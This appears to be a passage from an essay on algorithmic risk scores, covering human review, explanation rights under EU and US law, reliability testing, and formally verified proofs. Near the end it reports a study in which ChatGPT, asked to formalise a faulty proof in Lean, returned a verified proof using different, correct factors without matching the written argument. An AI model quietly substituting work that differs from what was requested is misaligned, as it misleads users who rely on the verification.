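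Another option is to show the output less often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a system that gives advice only when the algorithm is likely to be more accurate than the person's first estimate. This avoided some misleading advice. People also responded more strongly to advice when they received it less often, perhaps because they had not become used to it. The researchers say the cause needs further study.

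### Can review rescue an unfit model?

Governments often defend a risk score by saying that a person makes the final decision. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, partly because it expected them to disregard a score that didn't fit the other facts about a defendant. Some laws also give people a right to human review, so it matters whether review works.

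Critics reply that if the model predicts better than the reviewers, the reviewers' changes will mostly make its predictions worse. They add that the office shouldn't use a model that predicts worse than its reviewers, because review won't make it a good one.

The dilemma is too simple, because it compares averages. A model can be better for most clients while a caseworker is better for the few with a "broken leg", a decisive fact the model lacks. If she can recognise those clients, the two together do better than either alone. But the critics are right about faults that affect every client's score. If the score counts a two-week job as success, no caseworker can correct this client by client, because she doesn't know what each score would have been under a better definition. And if she averages her judgement with every output, as the participants in the demand experiment did, worthless scores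 will make her less accurate.

Amnesty International makes a broader case in *Automating Suspicion* (2026), part of its campaign to ban risk profiling (estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule) in policing, migration and social security. It argues that reviewers may hesitate to contradict a system they think is neutral, or may not have time to examine each case properly. Amnesty has also documented officials who could not override what they called a clear error. It argues that review comes too late because the system has already singled people out for scrutiny, which can be discriminatory whatever the reviewer decides.

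The weakest part of this argument is the claim that people generally defer to machines. The hotline workers often departed from the score even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, and the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. People do seem to defer more under time pressure. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which studies college advisers, cites a finding by Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. An official who can't override the output is not a safeguard, but an office can give officials that power.

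The argument about timing is much stronger, and none of these experiments addresses it. In Rotterdam, a reviewer who cleared a woman of fraud could not undo the investigation that her score had triggered. Amnesty International concludes that review is an insufficient safeguard even when it is meaningful, and this seems right for scores that trigger an investigation.

It applies less to Karin, as long as her caseworker reviews the score before the office sends her on the course. But if the office reviews only clients above the 50% line, nobody will look at Nadia's 30%, and her caseworker will never get to mention her mother. Because the hotline workers handled every call, they could correct scores that were too low.

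Defenders of review can answer that most failures come from giving reviewers the wrong task. The evidence supports a narrower task, in which the caseworker would record facts the model has not received, for clients with low scores as well as high ones, and the office would use later outcomes to work out how much each kind of fact should change the estimate. The office could then do the multiplication itself, which would avoid double counting for facts common enough to measure. The caseworker would decide alone only for a real broken leg, a decisive fact too rare to measure, and the office would check afterwards whether more than half of her reversals had been right.

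Nobody has tested this whole arrangement on jobseekers. It could fail if caseworkers find out that a formula discounts what they report and start to exaggerate. Agarwal and colleagues mention such strategic reporting but leave it for future research. For their own cases, they calculate that unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's output correctly with their own judgment, it would be best to send most cases to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

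The arrangement also depends on the reviewer knowing the person. If a caseworker has ten minutes, has never met Nadia and sees the same 50 answers as the model, she can add only random error unless she asks Nadia for more information.

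## Can the person concerned recognise and contest the reasons?

Nadia could explain the two-year gap in her work history without waiting for her caseworker to ask about her mother, but only if she knows that the gap counted against her and can guess why. This gets harder when a model uses facts that people would never think to explain.

### The statistical individual

Bjerring and Busch compare the way models represent people with three philosophical accounts of what makes someone the person they are. On the biological account, a woman is the same person she was ten years ago because she is the same living organism. On the psychological account, she is the same person because she still has enough of the same memories, beliefs and desires. On the narrative account, she makes herself one person by fitting the events of her life into a story that must be coherent and agree reasonably well with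 the world and with what other people say about her.

All three accounts connect a person's past with their future, but a model can make predictions without that connection. When a bank's model predicts that a man will default on a loan, it compares him with people whose recorded properties are similar and infers that he will probably behave as they did. Bjerring and Busch call the man, as the model represents him, a *statistical individual*. He is a bundle of properties, some of which define his reference class and the rest of which the model infers from his membership of that class.

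This picture can conflict with the man's view of himself even if both start from the same facts. Suppose he has a history of overdrafts and late bills. The model treats these as signs of a future default, while he sees them as the way he learned to handle money. His view doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, because many people who later defaulted probably saw their past the same way. His account should change the bank's assessment only if it comes with facts that distinguish him from them, such as a year of regular savings.

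At least he can recognise the overdrafts as part of his financial life. Bjerring and Busch are more concerned about properties that people can't recognise like this, which they call *non-self-relatable*. As a rough test, they count a property as self-relatable in some context if the person would mention it in the part of their complete autobiography about that context. A typical borrower would not mention in the chapter about money that he leaves his phone on the charger overnight, so this property is non-self-relatable when a bank assesses his credit, though it might belong in a chapter about insomnia.

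Their main example is ASTA, a Danish algorithm that estimated unemployed people's risk of long-term unemployment from 50 inputs and is no longer in use. Many of the inputs had an obvious connection with finding work, but Bjerring and Busch pick out six that did not:

- whether the client lets the job centre send text messages;
- whether the client lets it send emails;
- whether the client lives in an apartment;
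- how many social workers are involved in the case;
- the average time of day of the client's meetings with the job centre;
- the longitude of the client's home.

Hardly anyone would mention these when describing their working life, and a client who learned that his meeting times had raised his risk would struggle to see how they were relevant to him. Bjerring and Busch expect such properties to become more common as models take in more data. They cite a 2020 study by Stachl and colleagues, which found that people who used weather apps more tended to be more conscientious. A lender that scores conscientiousness could therefore refuse someone a loan partly because he rarely uses weather apps.

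### Does a reason have to fit someone's story?

Bjerring and Busch are probably right that such reasons feel alien, though they rely on their own intuitions about autobiographies rather than on interviews with jobseekers. But whether people can relate to a property often depends on how someone describes it. In Denmark, longitude roughly separates Jutland in the west from Copenhagen in the east, so it may have given ASTA some information about the local labour market. Most clients would find "your home is at 8.5 degrees east" meaningless, but they could easily include "there are few jobs in my trade in western Jutland" in a life story.

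A translation like this can also be wrong. Bjerring and Busch speculate that people who never have meetings before noon may sleep at unusual hours, and that people who can't be reached by email may not fit into a digital workplace. But they point out that a client might have been between phones or had his email hacked, and the inputs don't show this. If the office turns "no emails" into "poor digital skills", the client gets a reason he can understand and dispute, but the model never had any information about his skills. Reporting only the bare fact is faithful to the model, but it leaves him little to dispute except whether the entry is correct.

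A good reason doesn't have to be self-relatable. Few people would mention their blood potassium level in an autobiography, but a patient will usually accept it as a reason for changing a drug. The doctor can explain what potassium does to the heart and measure the level again next week. A self-relatable fact can also be a bad reason. An employment office should ignore someone's religion, even though it may be a large part of her autobiography.

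The autobiography test is therefore a poor guide to which properties a model should use, but a better one to whether the person can help check the output, because people usually know the background to the events in their own story. Nadia knows why there is a gap in her work history. A client who has had three social workers may not know whether the office assigned them because his case was difficult or because the first two went on leave.

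Bjerring and Busch concede that what people find relatable can change. Someone who discovered that his charging habits were crucial to his financial identity might add them to the book. But if he adds them only because a bank refused him a loan over them, any property could become relatable once a model has used it. The test can identify alien properties only if we ask what people would have included before they heard about the score, or whether they have since learned something that explains the correlation.

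An odd property may also be worth using because it predicts well. If meeting times improved ASTA's forecasts, then without them the office would have sent some people on courses they didn't need and missed others who needed one. Bjerring and Busch don't report how much the six odd inputs contributed, but large sets of properties have predicted life outcomes poorly, which suggests that the office should check. It could train the model with and without the six inputs and compare the two versions on new clients. If the accuracy hardly changes, the office can drop these inputs and no longer has to explain them.

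### Knowing in advance what will count

A property can be easy to recognise and predict well, and still be unfair to use. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, asks what it means to treat someone as an individual when police and courts use risk scores. She rejects the idea that it means using more facts about each person. A model with a large property set can make highly personal predictions, but it still judges people by how others like them have behaved. On her account, treating people as individuals means distributing the benefits and burdens of public law fairly among them. From this she derives three conditions for any property that authorities use as a predictor in criminal law:

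- *Control:* people can deliberately change or avoid the property.
- *Transparency:* people know that it counts, and roughly how.
- *Burdens:* if using it imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the benefits to those same people outweigh them.

Control and transparency together require that people can anticipate what will count against them and avoid it, as they can with a published law. This rules out predictions based on age, race and gender, and also on properties people have little real chance of changing, such as a poor education or a home in a high-crime neighbourhood. Jorgensen doubts that the remaining properties would predict street crime well enough to justify using them.

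Publishing a model that uses hundreds of properties would not be enough to let people predict its output. If Rotterdam had published its entire fraud model, a welfare recipient could have worked out her current score with enough patience. But she might still not have known how to live to keep it low, because the effect of one answer could depend on the others.

A plain sum would be easier to anticipate but could intrude much further into people's lives. If 300 everyday habits each add a little to a risk score, someone who wants to stay below the line has to watch all of them. Jorgensen quotes Barbara Underwood's 1979 warning that respect for autonomy also counts against using behaviour that people can control but that we generally regard as private. Using a very large set of everyday properties can therefore fail either because people can't anticipate the score or because they can do so only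 by organising their lives around it.

Jorgensen makes a related objection, arguing that deep machine learning tends towards retroactivity because it finds correlations nobody expected and so gives significance to properties that seemed harmless when people acquired them. For example, Karin might register at eleven at night in March, and in June the office might train a new model that assigns a higher risk to people who register late at night. She could not have known in March to register earlier, because nobody knew that the time would count.

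The office might want to keep such properties secret so that clients can't manipulate them. According to Jorgensen, manipulation is a problem only if four things are true: the property is weakly connected with what the authority wants to know, people can change it, changing it is easy, and the change doesn't affect the real outcome. If the office publishes that having no driving licence adds 0.4 to the total, some clients may learn to drive and find work more easily, which is what the office wants. If it publishes that a late form adds 0.3, clients will send the form at nine and be just as hard to place. The office therefore has the strongest reason to hide odd properties, which are also the ones clients are least likely to guess.

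Jorgensen rejects nearly all secrecy in criminal law, because a wrong suspicion can harm people so much. Like Rudin, she thinks courts would lose little accuracy by giving up complex models. She writes that COMPAS uses up to 137 features of a person's file and, by its company's own figures, is right about 68% of the time. In 2018, Dressel and Farid found that a linear model with seven features did about as well, and that two features, age and the number of previous convictions, were enough. This comparison is old and concerns one prediction task, so it doesn't show that large sets of features are useless everywhere.

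Jorgensen restricts her requirement to criminal law and accepts that authorities may use secret predictors in many administrative decisions. The requirement would make little sense in medicine, where patients don't need a fair chance to avoid a correct diagnosis. Rotterdam's score is close to criminal law because it exposed people to investigation. Karin's course is harder to classify. If it helps her find work, the benefit may outweigh the burden, and it matters less that she couldn't have avoided it. If it mostly just takes up eight weeks of her time, she has a much stronger claim to have known in advance what would send her there.

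### When EU law gives a right to an explanation

After a decision, people need an explanation to hold the decision-maker to account. Jorgensen attributes this argument to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, and adds that the person must be able to understand the explanation and that it must relate to how the authority actually decided. European law now contains versions of both requirements.

The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the person can still state their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Legislation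 that authorises such decisions must itself include suitable safeguards.

Article 15 gives people access to the data that an organisation processes about them, whether or not a human makes the decision. Karin can use it to find the wrong entry about her driving licence and have it corrected, which is the simplest way to contest an output. Checking the data takes longer when the property set is larger. At ten seconds per entry, Karin would need about 14 hours to check a file of 5,000 entries. She also couldn't check some entries from memory, such as the longitude of her home.

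For solely automated decisions, Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An organisation could once hope to avoid this duty by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency.

SCHUFA scores how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and supplies the scores to lenders. It argued that it made no decisions, because any harm came from the lenders' independent decisions. According to the National Law Review, the court disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), an online forum on constitutional law, explains that the court relied on the German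 judges' account that lenders nearly always refused people with poor scores.

If a company calculates Karin's score and her office nearly always follows it, the same reasoning would probably give her a right to an explanation of how the score came about, even if a caseworker signs the letter. But if the caseworker considers each case properly and often departs from the score, the decision is no longer solely automated, and Karin may lose that right.

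### What the Court of Justice counts as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU had to decide what "meaningful information" is. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

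The Austrian court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check that this information was accurate, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this, CK could have traced her score and compared it with other people's.

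The CJEU set a different standard. CK can demand a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. However complex the computation, the agency must explain the procedure so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the agency used them.

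Of the four abilities, this standard therefore requires that people can understand the reasons well enough to contest the output, but not that they can trace the computation. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful.

The court suggested that it may be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation does this. The office could tell Karin in its letter that she would not have had to attend without the earlier year out of work. It could check this by running the model once without that year, even if the model is a network.

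Such explanations work less well when many small effects add up, as they did for Jonas. Suppose a model uses 5,000 yes-or-no properties, each "yes" adds 0.01 to the total, and a client's total is 0.2 above the line. At least 21 of his answers would have to change for him to fall below it. The office could truthfully write that changing any single entry in his file would not have changed the result. He would understand that sentence but not know what to contest. A list of all 5,000 effects would be complete but not concise, and the judgment doesn't settle how an organisation should choose among the many groups of changes that would have been enough to alter the result.

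People also have to trust that the explanation is true, and the Austrian court worried that an agency could give CK false information without her noticing. The CJEU held that if the agency's two results for CK differed, the agency would have to explain the difference, but it didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum. An organisation that withholds material because it is a trade secret or contains other people's data must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

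Under this arrangement, an authority or court may be able to trace an output that the person can't. This is sensible if the authority has the staff and the time. But most people will never bring such a case over a €10 phone contract, and CK's dispute had been running since at least 2019. An office that uses a short points table can offer more by attaching it to its letter. The table alone may not be a sufficient explanation, but it would let Karin or a friend check the letter without going to court.

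Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that a right to explanation can work for complex models. He argues that methods such as SHAP and LIME only approximate a model's reasoning, so their explanations may be inaccurate or create misplaced trust. He would allow fully automated decisions only with models simple enough to interpret, and would not automate predictions that depend on what people choose to do, such as whether a student will drop out.

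His criticism is strong against explanations that rank a model's reasons by an approximate method, because an approximation may not describe the principles "actually applied". It is weaker against counterfactuals, which the office can verify exactly. But a correct counterfactual doesn't show that the entry it names should count. To judge whether it should, Karin needs to know why the office thinks earlier unemployment is relevant and how well the score has worked for people like her.

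### Decisions in which a person takes part

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a human decides their case with the help of a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and services, so the Act would probably cover Karin's score. Under Article 86, which Douglas quotes, she could obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only if the decision affects her legally or in a similarly significant way and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

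These words require reasons for the decision, but not necessarily for the model's output. A caseworker could explain that the score was 62%, that the office normally sends people above 50% on the course, and that she found nothing in Karin's file to justify an exception. This explanation describes the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, and the caseworker could give it for a model of any size. If the courts accept it, the office can comply with Article 86 even with a very large property set, but Karin will learn almost nothing about why her score was 62%. If they also require the main reasons for the score, the office faces the same difficulties as under the GDPR.

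It is not entirely clear when people can start to use this right. An EU amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment postponed most of the rules for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed parts listed in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

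But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk has been postponed to December 2027. Someone who wants an explanation before then would have to persuade a court that a system can be high-risk before that rule applies. They may not even know to ask, because the duty to tell people that such a system is involved in a decision about them has been postponed to the same date.

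Systems already in use may stay exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to organisations that use older high-risk systems only if the design of those systems changes significantly after the new date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If Karin's office introduces its score before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, she may have to wait until 2030 to rely on Article 86. The GDPR still protects her in the meantime, because the amended AI Act generally leaves it unaffected, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

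### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right of this kind, but it has long had one for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects a consumer's application for credit must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The Act covers only credit, so it would not help an American jobseeker in Karin's position.

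The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but it states that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must draw the reasons from the factors its system actually scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This is easy enough if two or three factors clearly decided the case. But if hundreds of small factors added up to a refusal, a list of four can be accurate and still explain very little, as in Jonas's letter.

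Lenders also have some freedom in choosing the reasons. The commentary allows them to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and to report the largest shortfalls. These comparisons can give different answers, as in this invented example:

| | Points for income | Points for credit history |
|---|---|---|
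| This applicant | 10 | 5 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 30 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 40 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost more points on income (20) than on credit history (15). Compared with everyone, she lost more on credit history (35) than on income (25). The lender can report both factors when there are only two, but when there are hundreds, the choice of comparison may determine which four she hears about.

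The commentary directly addresses non-self-relatable properties. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against her. The rule therefore requires only part of one of the four abilities, giving reasons. The applicant learns which facts explain the refusal but not why they matter. Knowing the facts still helps her find a wrong entry.

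The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also said that lenders who use approximate explanation methods must be able to validate them, and that this may be impossible for some models. In 2023, it warned lenders against just ticking the nearest reason on a sample form. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of what they buy, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

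These circulars may no longer reflect the Bureau's position in late 2026. Under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and said it would issue guidance only where necessary. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpret. A lender whose model uses thousands of inputs can meet that duty if it can reliably find the principal reasons and name them in ordinary words. If the model relies on something like another company's unexplained "stability index", naming the index would give the applicant nothing to compare with her own records.

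## Can tested reliability replace understanding?

People rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs in 2019 to argue that medicine should judge models mainly by how well they perform in careful tests. If he is right, Karin's office could use a network nobody understands, as long as it had tested the network well enough.

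London also thinks that plausible theories have often misled doctors. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs for irregular heartbeats, which can be a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but in a trial of 1,498 patients, 63 of the 755 who took one of two such drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

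### Trusting a process by its record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a general version of this view in 2018, at first for computer simulations. According to their *computational reliabilism*, a person may trust an output without knowing how the model produced it, if the process behind it reliably gives correct outputs. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, list four safeguards that can support such trust. For Karin's score, they might look like this:

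- *Verification and validation:* the office checks that the program computes the model correctly, and compares its outputs with the outcomes of clients who were not in the training data.
- *Robustness analysis:* it repeats the test under other conditions, such as in another district or during a recession.
- *A history of implementations:* it records where this score and similar ones have worked and where they have failed.
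- *Expert knowledge:* people who study the labour market judge whether the model deserves trust.

Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want to understand a model for some further purpose, which they can often achieve more directly. For example, the journalists in Rotterdam didn't need an explanation of the fraud score's 500 trees to test whether it treated women differently. On Krishnan's view, an office needs a separate test for each concern. Grote and colleagues report that she still considers transparency important for scientific discovery and public trust.

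London would limit each model to the tasks for which people have confirmed its accuracy. If a person makes the final decision, testing the model alone is not enough. Genin and Grote argue that, ideally, randomised trials would test whether a model makes doctors' decisions more reliable, although such trials are harder to design for models than for drugs. Karin's office could give the score to half of its caseworkers, chosen at random, and compare how long the two groups' clients stay out of work.

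The comparison with medicine has a weakness, because when people rely on something they don't understand, somebody else often understands it. Ratti says in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that scientists control a method to the extent that it follows their field's standards and at least one of them can trace how it produced its result. A biologist can do this for a patient's PCR test, which copies genetic material until a laboratory can detect it. There may be no expert who can do it for a large network. Ratti still thinks that scientists can keep meaningful control over other parts of the work.

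### What a test guarantees

The strongest argument for reliance is that a test works equally well for a model of any size. Suppose a model's yes-or-no output is right for a share $a$ of all clients, and for a share $\hat a$ of $N$ randomly chosen test clients. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$P\bigl(|\hat a-a|>\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

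With 4,700 test clients, the chance that a model's error rate in the test differs from its true error rate by more than two percentage points is below 5%. This limit doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it applies to both a points table and a network with a billion weights.

The guarantee requires that the office did not use the test clients to choose the model. Suppose it tries 20 networks on the same 500 clients, and each network is right for 70% of all clients. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best one will typically score about 74% by luck. Grote and colleagues therefore say that an office can use a test set only once. Results on the training data are even less reliable, since a large network can fit pure noise almost perfectly and then fail on new cases.

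Like the guarantee for the blood-pressure ranges, this one holds only on average, so a model could pass the test and still be wrong for most villagers. Stefan Buijsman has suggested that a process can justify a belief if it is reliable in a limited range of similar cases. This is closer to what Karin would want, but somebody has to decide which cases are similar to hers, and that is the reference class problem again.

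### When conditions change

A test measures a model's accuracy for the population it sampled. That accuracy is no longer guaranteed when the population changes, for example when a virus mutates and its early symptoms stop predicting infection.

Using a model can change the outcomes it predicts, which researchers call *performativity*. Suppose 1,000 clients each have a 60% risk of long-term unemployment without the course and 45% with it. The model correctly estimates their risk without the course at 60%, so the office sends them all on it, and a year later 450 are still out of work. Someone who tested the scores against these outcomes would think they were 15 points too high. If the office retrained the model on the new records, similar clients might score 45%, fall below the 50% line and miss the course, and their risk would be 60% again.

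A model can also pass its test for a reason that later stops applying. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. The only supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with large feet happen to be faster. The rule works every season until the supplier changes its colours. The coach could not have predicted this from past results, but someone who knew why the rule worked would know to watch for a change in the colours.

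I think this is the best practical argument for understanding a model, because people who understand it can recognize when an old test no longer applies. More frequent testing is a partial substitute. It works well for a spam filter, whose users notice mistakes the same day, but Karin's office has to wait twelve months for each outcome. If a large employer closes in January, the office may use a failing score for most of the year before the records show the problem.

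Grote and colleagues also object that the last two safeguards of computational reliabilism depend on a field having settled standards for using models and experts who can judge them. In criminal justice and medicine, people still disagree about how much weight to give a model's output, and introducing models disrupts existing standards. Computational reliabilism may therefore require some of the guidance it is supposed to provide. This is less of a problem for a model with years of good results in one narrow task than for a new score.

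### Accuracy without reasons

People could still have a complaint about a model that stayed accurate. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to hold decision-makers to account, and her argument applies however accurate the model is. She thinks they also need to know how an institution's rules work so that they can plan ahead. Karin can't get an explanation or learn how the rules work from a model's high average accuracy.

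Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that a model should usually be compared with a bureaucracy rather than with one person's judgement. They are answering the common argument that human decision-makers are opaque too, and often less accurate. Bureaucracies have fixed rules, written reasons and appeals because individual officials are inconsistent and can't always explain themselves. If a model replaces the whole procedure, the opacity of officials doesn't justify dropping these protections.

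They also distinguish two ways a decision can be arbitrary, following Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. An office may apply its rules inconsistently, or it may consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it. A tested model helps with consistency, and its accuracy is some reason to use it, provided it predicts the outcome that matters.

A reliability test can't establish this, because it only measures how well a model predicts the chosen outcome. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described an American algorithm for choosing patients who would receive extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients cost less than equally ill patients of other races because they sought and received less care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A model could predict costs very accurately and still have this fault. Similarly, Karin's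 office could accurately forecast who will find any job, however short, and still learn little about who will find lasting work.

It is also unclear how accurate a model has to be. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, models like those used in child protection typically have an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. This means that if we pick one case that turns out badly and one that doesn't, the model gives the first a higher score 70% to 80% of the time. That may save an agency many unnecessary visits, but a family can still lose a child because of a wrong prediction.

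Reliability can therefore help the office justify using a score, but Karin may still need to know the reasons for her own result to judge and contest it. The law partly recognises this need. As with purely statistical evidence, this matters more when the decision is about cutting her benefits than when it is about a voluntary course.

### Evidence from outside the model

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that evidence connecting a model to its subject is often more useful for understanding what the model predicts than looking inside the model. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

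Sullivan compares two neural networks built in roughly the same way. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless, and did so better than dermatologists on new images. The other classifies people as gay or heterosexual from photographs of their faces, and its developers reported that it was accurate when given five pictures of a person. The networks are about equally opaque. But doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, whereas scientists dispute whether facial shape is connected with sexual orientation. Sullivan concludes that the mole network can give us more understanding of its subject.

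This gives the labour-market researcher in Karin's district a useful role. The missing bus service is evidence that people without a licence have more trouble finding work there, though it doesn't show how a network reached 62%. Nobody has comparable evidence about clients who submit their forms late at night.

Sullivan thinks more evidence is needed when a mistake could cause more harm. She also accepts that evidence from outside the model is not always enough, because someone has to check that the model uses the pattern the evidence supports. If the network uses postcodes as a sign of ethnicity, for example, research on buses does little to justify its output. Her account is also about understanding a phenomenon in general, and good evidence about people without a licence doesn't settle whether 62% is right for Karin.

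A laboratory can determine whether a particular mole is cancerous by examining the tissue. Mathematicians can go further and use a computer to confirm a proof that no person has understood.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko pointed out that mathematicians had expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person could go through all of it. Nobody could do this with Appel and Haken's proof, so he argued that accepting the theorem meant relying partly on something like an experiment.

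Proof assistants reduce what people have to take on trust. A person or a program writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in this form in 2005. The kernel checks one step at a time, so a person doesn't have to grasp the whole proof. It applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a neural network found the proof.

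People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 *equals* the sum of two primes. If someone accidentally writes *at most* instead of *equals*, the proof takes a few lines, since there are arbitrarily large primes. The proof assistant Lean would accept this proof, although it has nothing to do with the conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls a theorem produced by this kind of mistake "true and off target". It discusses an earlier OpenAI release in which readers had to compare only twelve formal statements with the intended results, and check that the files added no axioms and did not use "sorry", a keyword that lets the writer leave a gap in a proof.

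A formal proof doesn't necessarily confirm the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x=0$, where the expression is 1. They asked for a Lean version of this argument, and ChatGPT returned a proof that Lean verified, but it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, instead of the ones in the written proof.

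Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. One estimate in the paper assumes control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They claim only that the Lean proof can't be used to confirm the paper, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

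### How mathematicians judged 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from about 4,000 problems given to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean.

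OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

Mathematicians' opinions have varied with the paper and with what they wanted from it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would instantly have earned a person a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about proofs without a Lean version. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University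 called some of the texts AI garbage. A mathematician in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

A correct but unreadable proof shows that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want ideas they can use elsewhere. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted did not endorse the AI-generated proofs, and maintains that people still need to understand such work and check it together.

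Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures don't affect whether a theorem with a verified formal proof is true, but they would help readers estimate how often the model is wrong in its other results. Until somebody checks the proofs of those results, readers have to judge them by the record of the process that produced them, as computational reliabilism recommends.

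### Why a risk score has no such certificate

Some claims about Karin's score do allow a similar check. A second program can confirm that the model returns 62% for her file. Researchers can also prove that some models meet a stated condition on every possible input. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks of 300 neurons designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. If its model is small enough, the office might be able to prove that changing only a client's sex never changes the decision.

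| Claim | What can confirm it |
|---|---|
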